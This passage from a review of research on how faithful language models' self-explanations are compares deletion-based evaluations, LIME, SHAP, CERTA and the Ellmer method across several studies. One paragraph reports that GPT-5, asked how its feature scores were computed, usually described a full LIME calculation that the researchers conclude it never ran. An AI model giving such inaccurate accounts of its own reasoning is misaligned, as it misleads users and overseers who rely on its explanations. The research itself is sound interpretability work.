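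The comparison gave the self-explanations an advantage. They were unordered sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them by searching for the words whose removal lowered the model's output most, but left LRP's words in LRP's own order. Masking the self-explanations in random order had a weaker effect. A fairer test would apply the same search to LRP's top words and exclude formatting tokens.

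Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Their task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for a Nikon camera. On ten datasets, they compared self-explanations from GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-8B with explanations from two methods that alter the records. LEMON is a variant of LIME, and CERTA replaces values with those of other records.

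LEMON and CERTA scored below 0.1 on the area measure of Atanasova and colleagues, where lower is better, while self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.31 for individual words. All pairwise differences were significant in tests across datasets after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two results are compatible. Deletion tests favour methods that alter the input. Teofili and colleagues tested two such methods, while Brandl and Eberle tested none. Only Brandl and Eberle reordered the self-explanations.

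Teofili and colleagues also gathered evidence without using deletion. They asked for explanations with three different prompts and compared the resulting rankings of the records' fields. For Claude and Llama, tau was often between 0 and 0.5, and for GPT-5 it averaged about 0.6. When they asked how the scores had been computed, GPT-5's replies usually described a complete LIME calculation, but several called the values "illustrative placeholders". Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the three models had run such an algorithm.

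They also propose a compromise called Ellmer, which collects the features that rank highest in the self-explanations from the three prompts and runs CERTA or LEMON mainly on those. This gave nearly the same deletion results with far fewer tokens, but Ellmer may never test an influential word that the self-explanations omit.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares SHAP with LLMs' self-reports on financial tables. One of its prompts asks whether a named feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact on the task, without showing a particular case. The answer describes the feature's global impact, so a local score can contradict it and still be faithful.

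Free-text explanations are harder to check because they don't assign scores to words. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that measures of the faithfulness of free-text explanations can disagree substantially. Admoni and colleagues compute attribution scores for the model's answer and for its written explanation, then correlate the two lists. On multiple-choice questions with two Llama models, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.11–0.22 with LIME and 0.39–0.46 with a version of integrated gradients.

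Part of this gap may be sampling noise, since LIME used only 500 altered prompts. But when Admoni and colleagues trained the models to produce explanations with higher correlations, the improvement under one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. So whether a self-explanation appears to match the model's answer depends on the attribution method used to check it.
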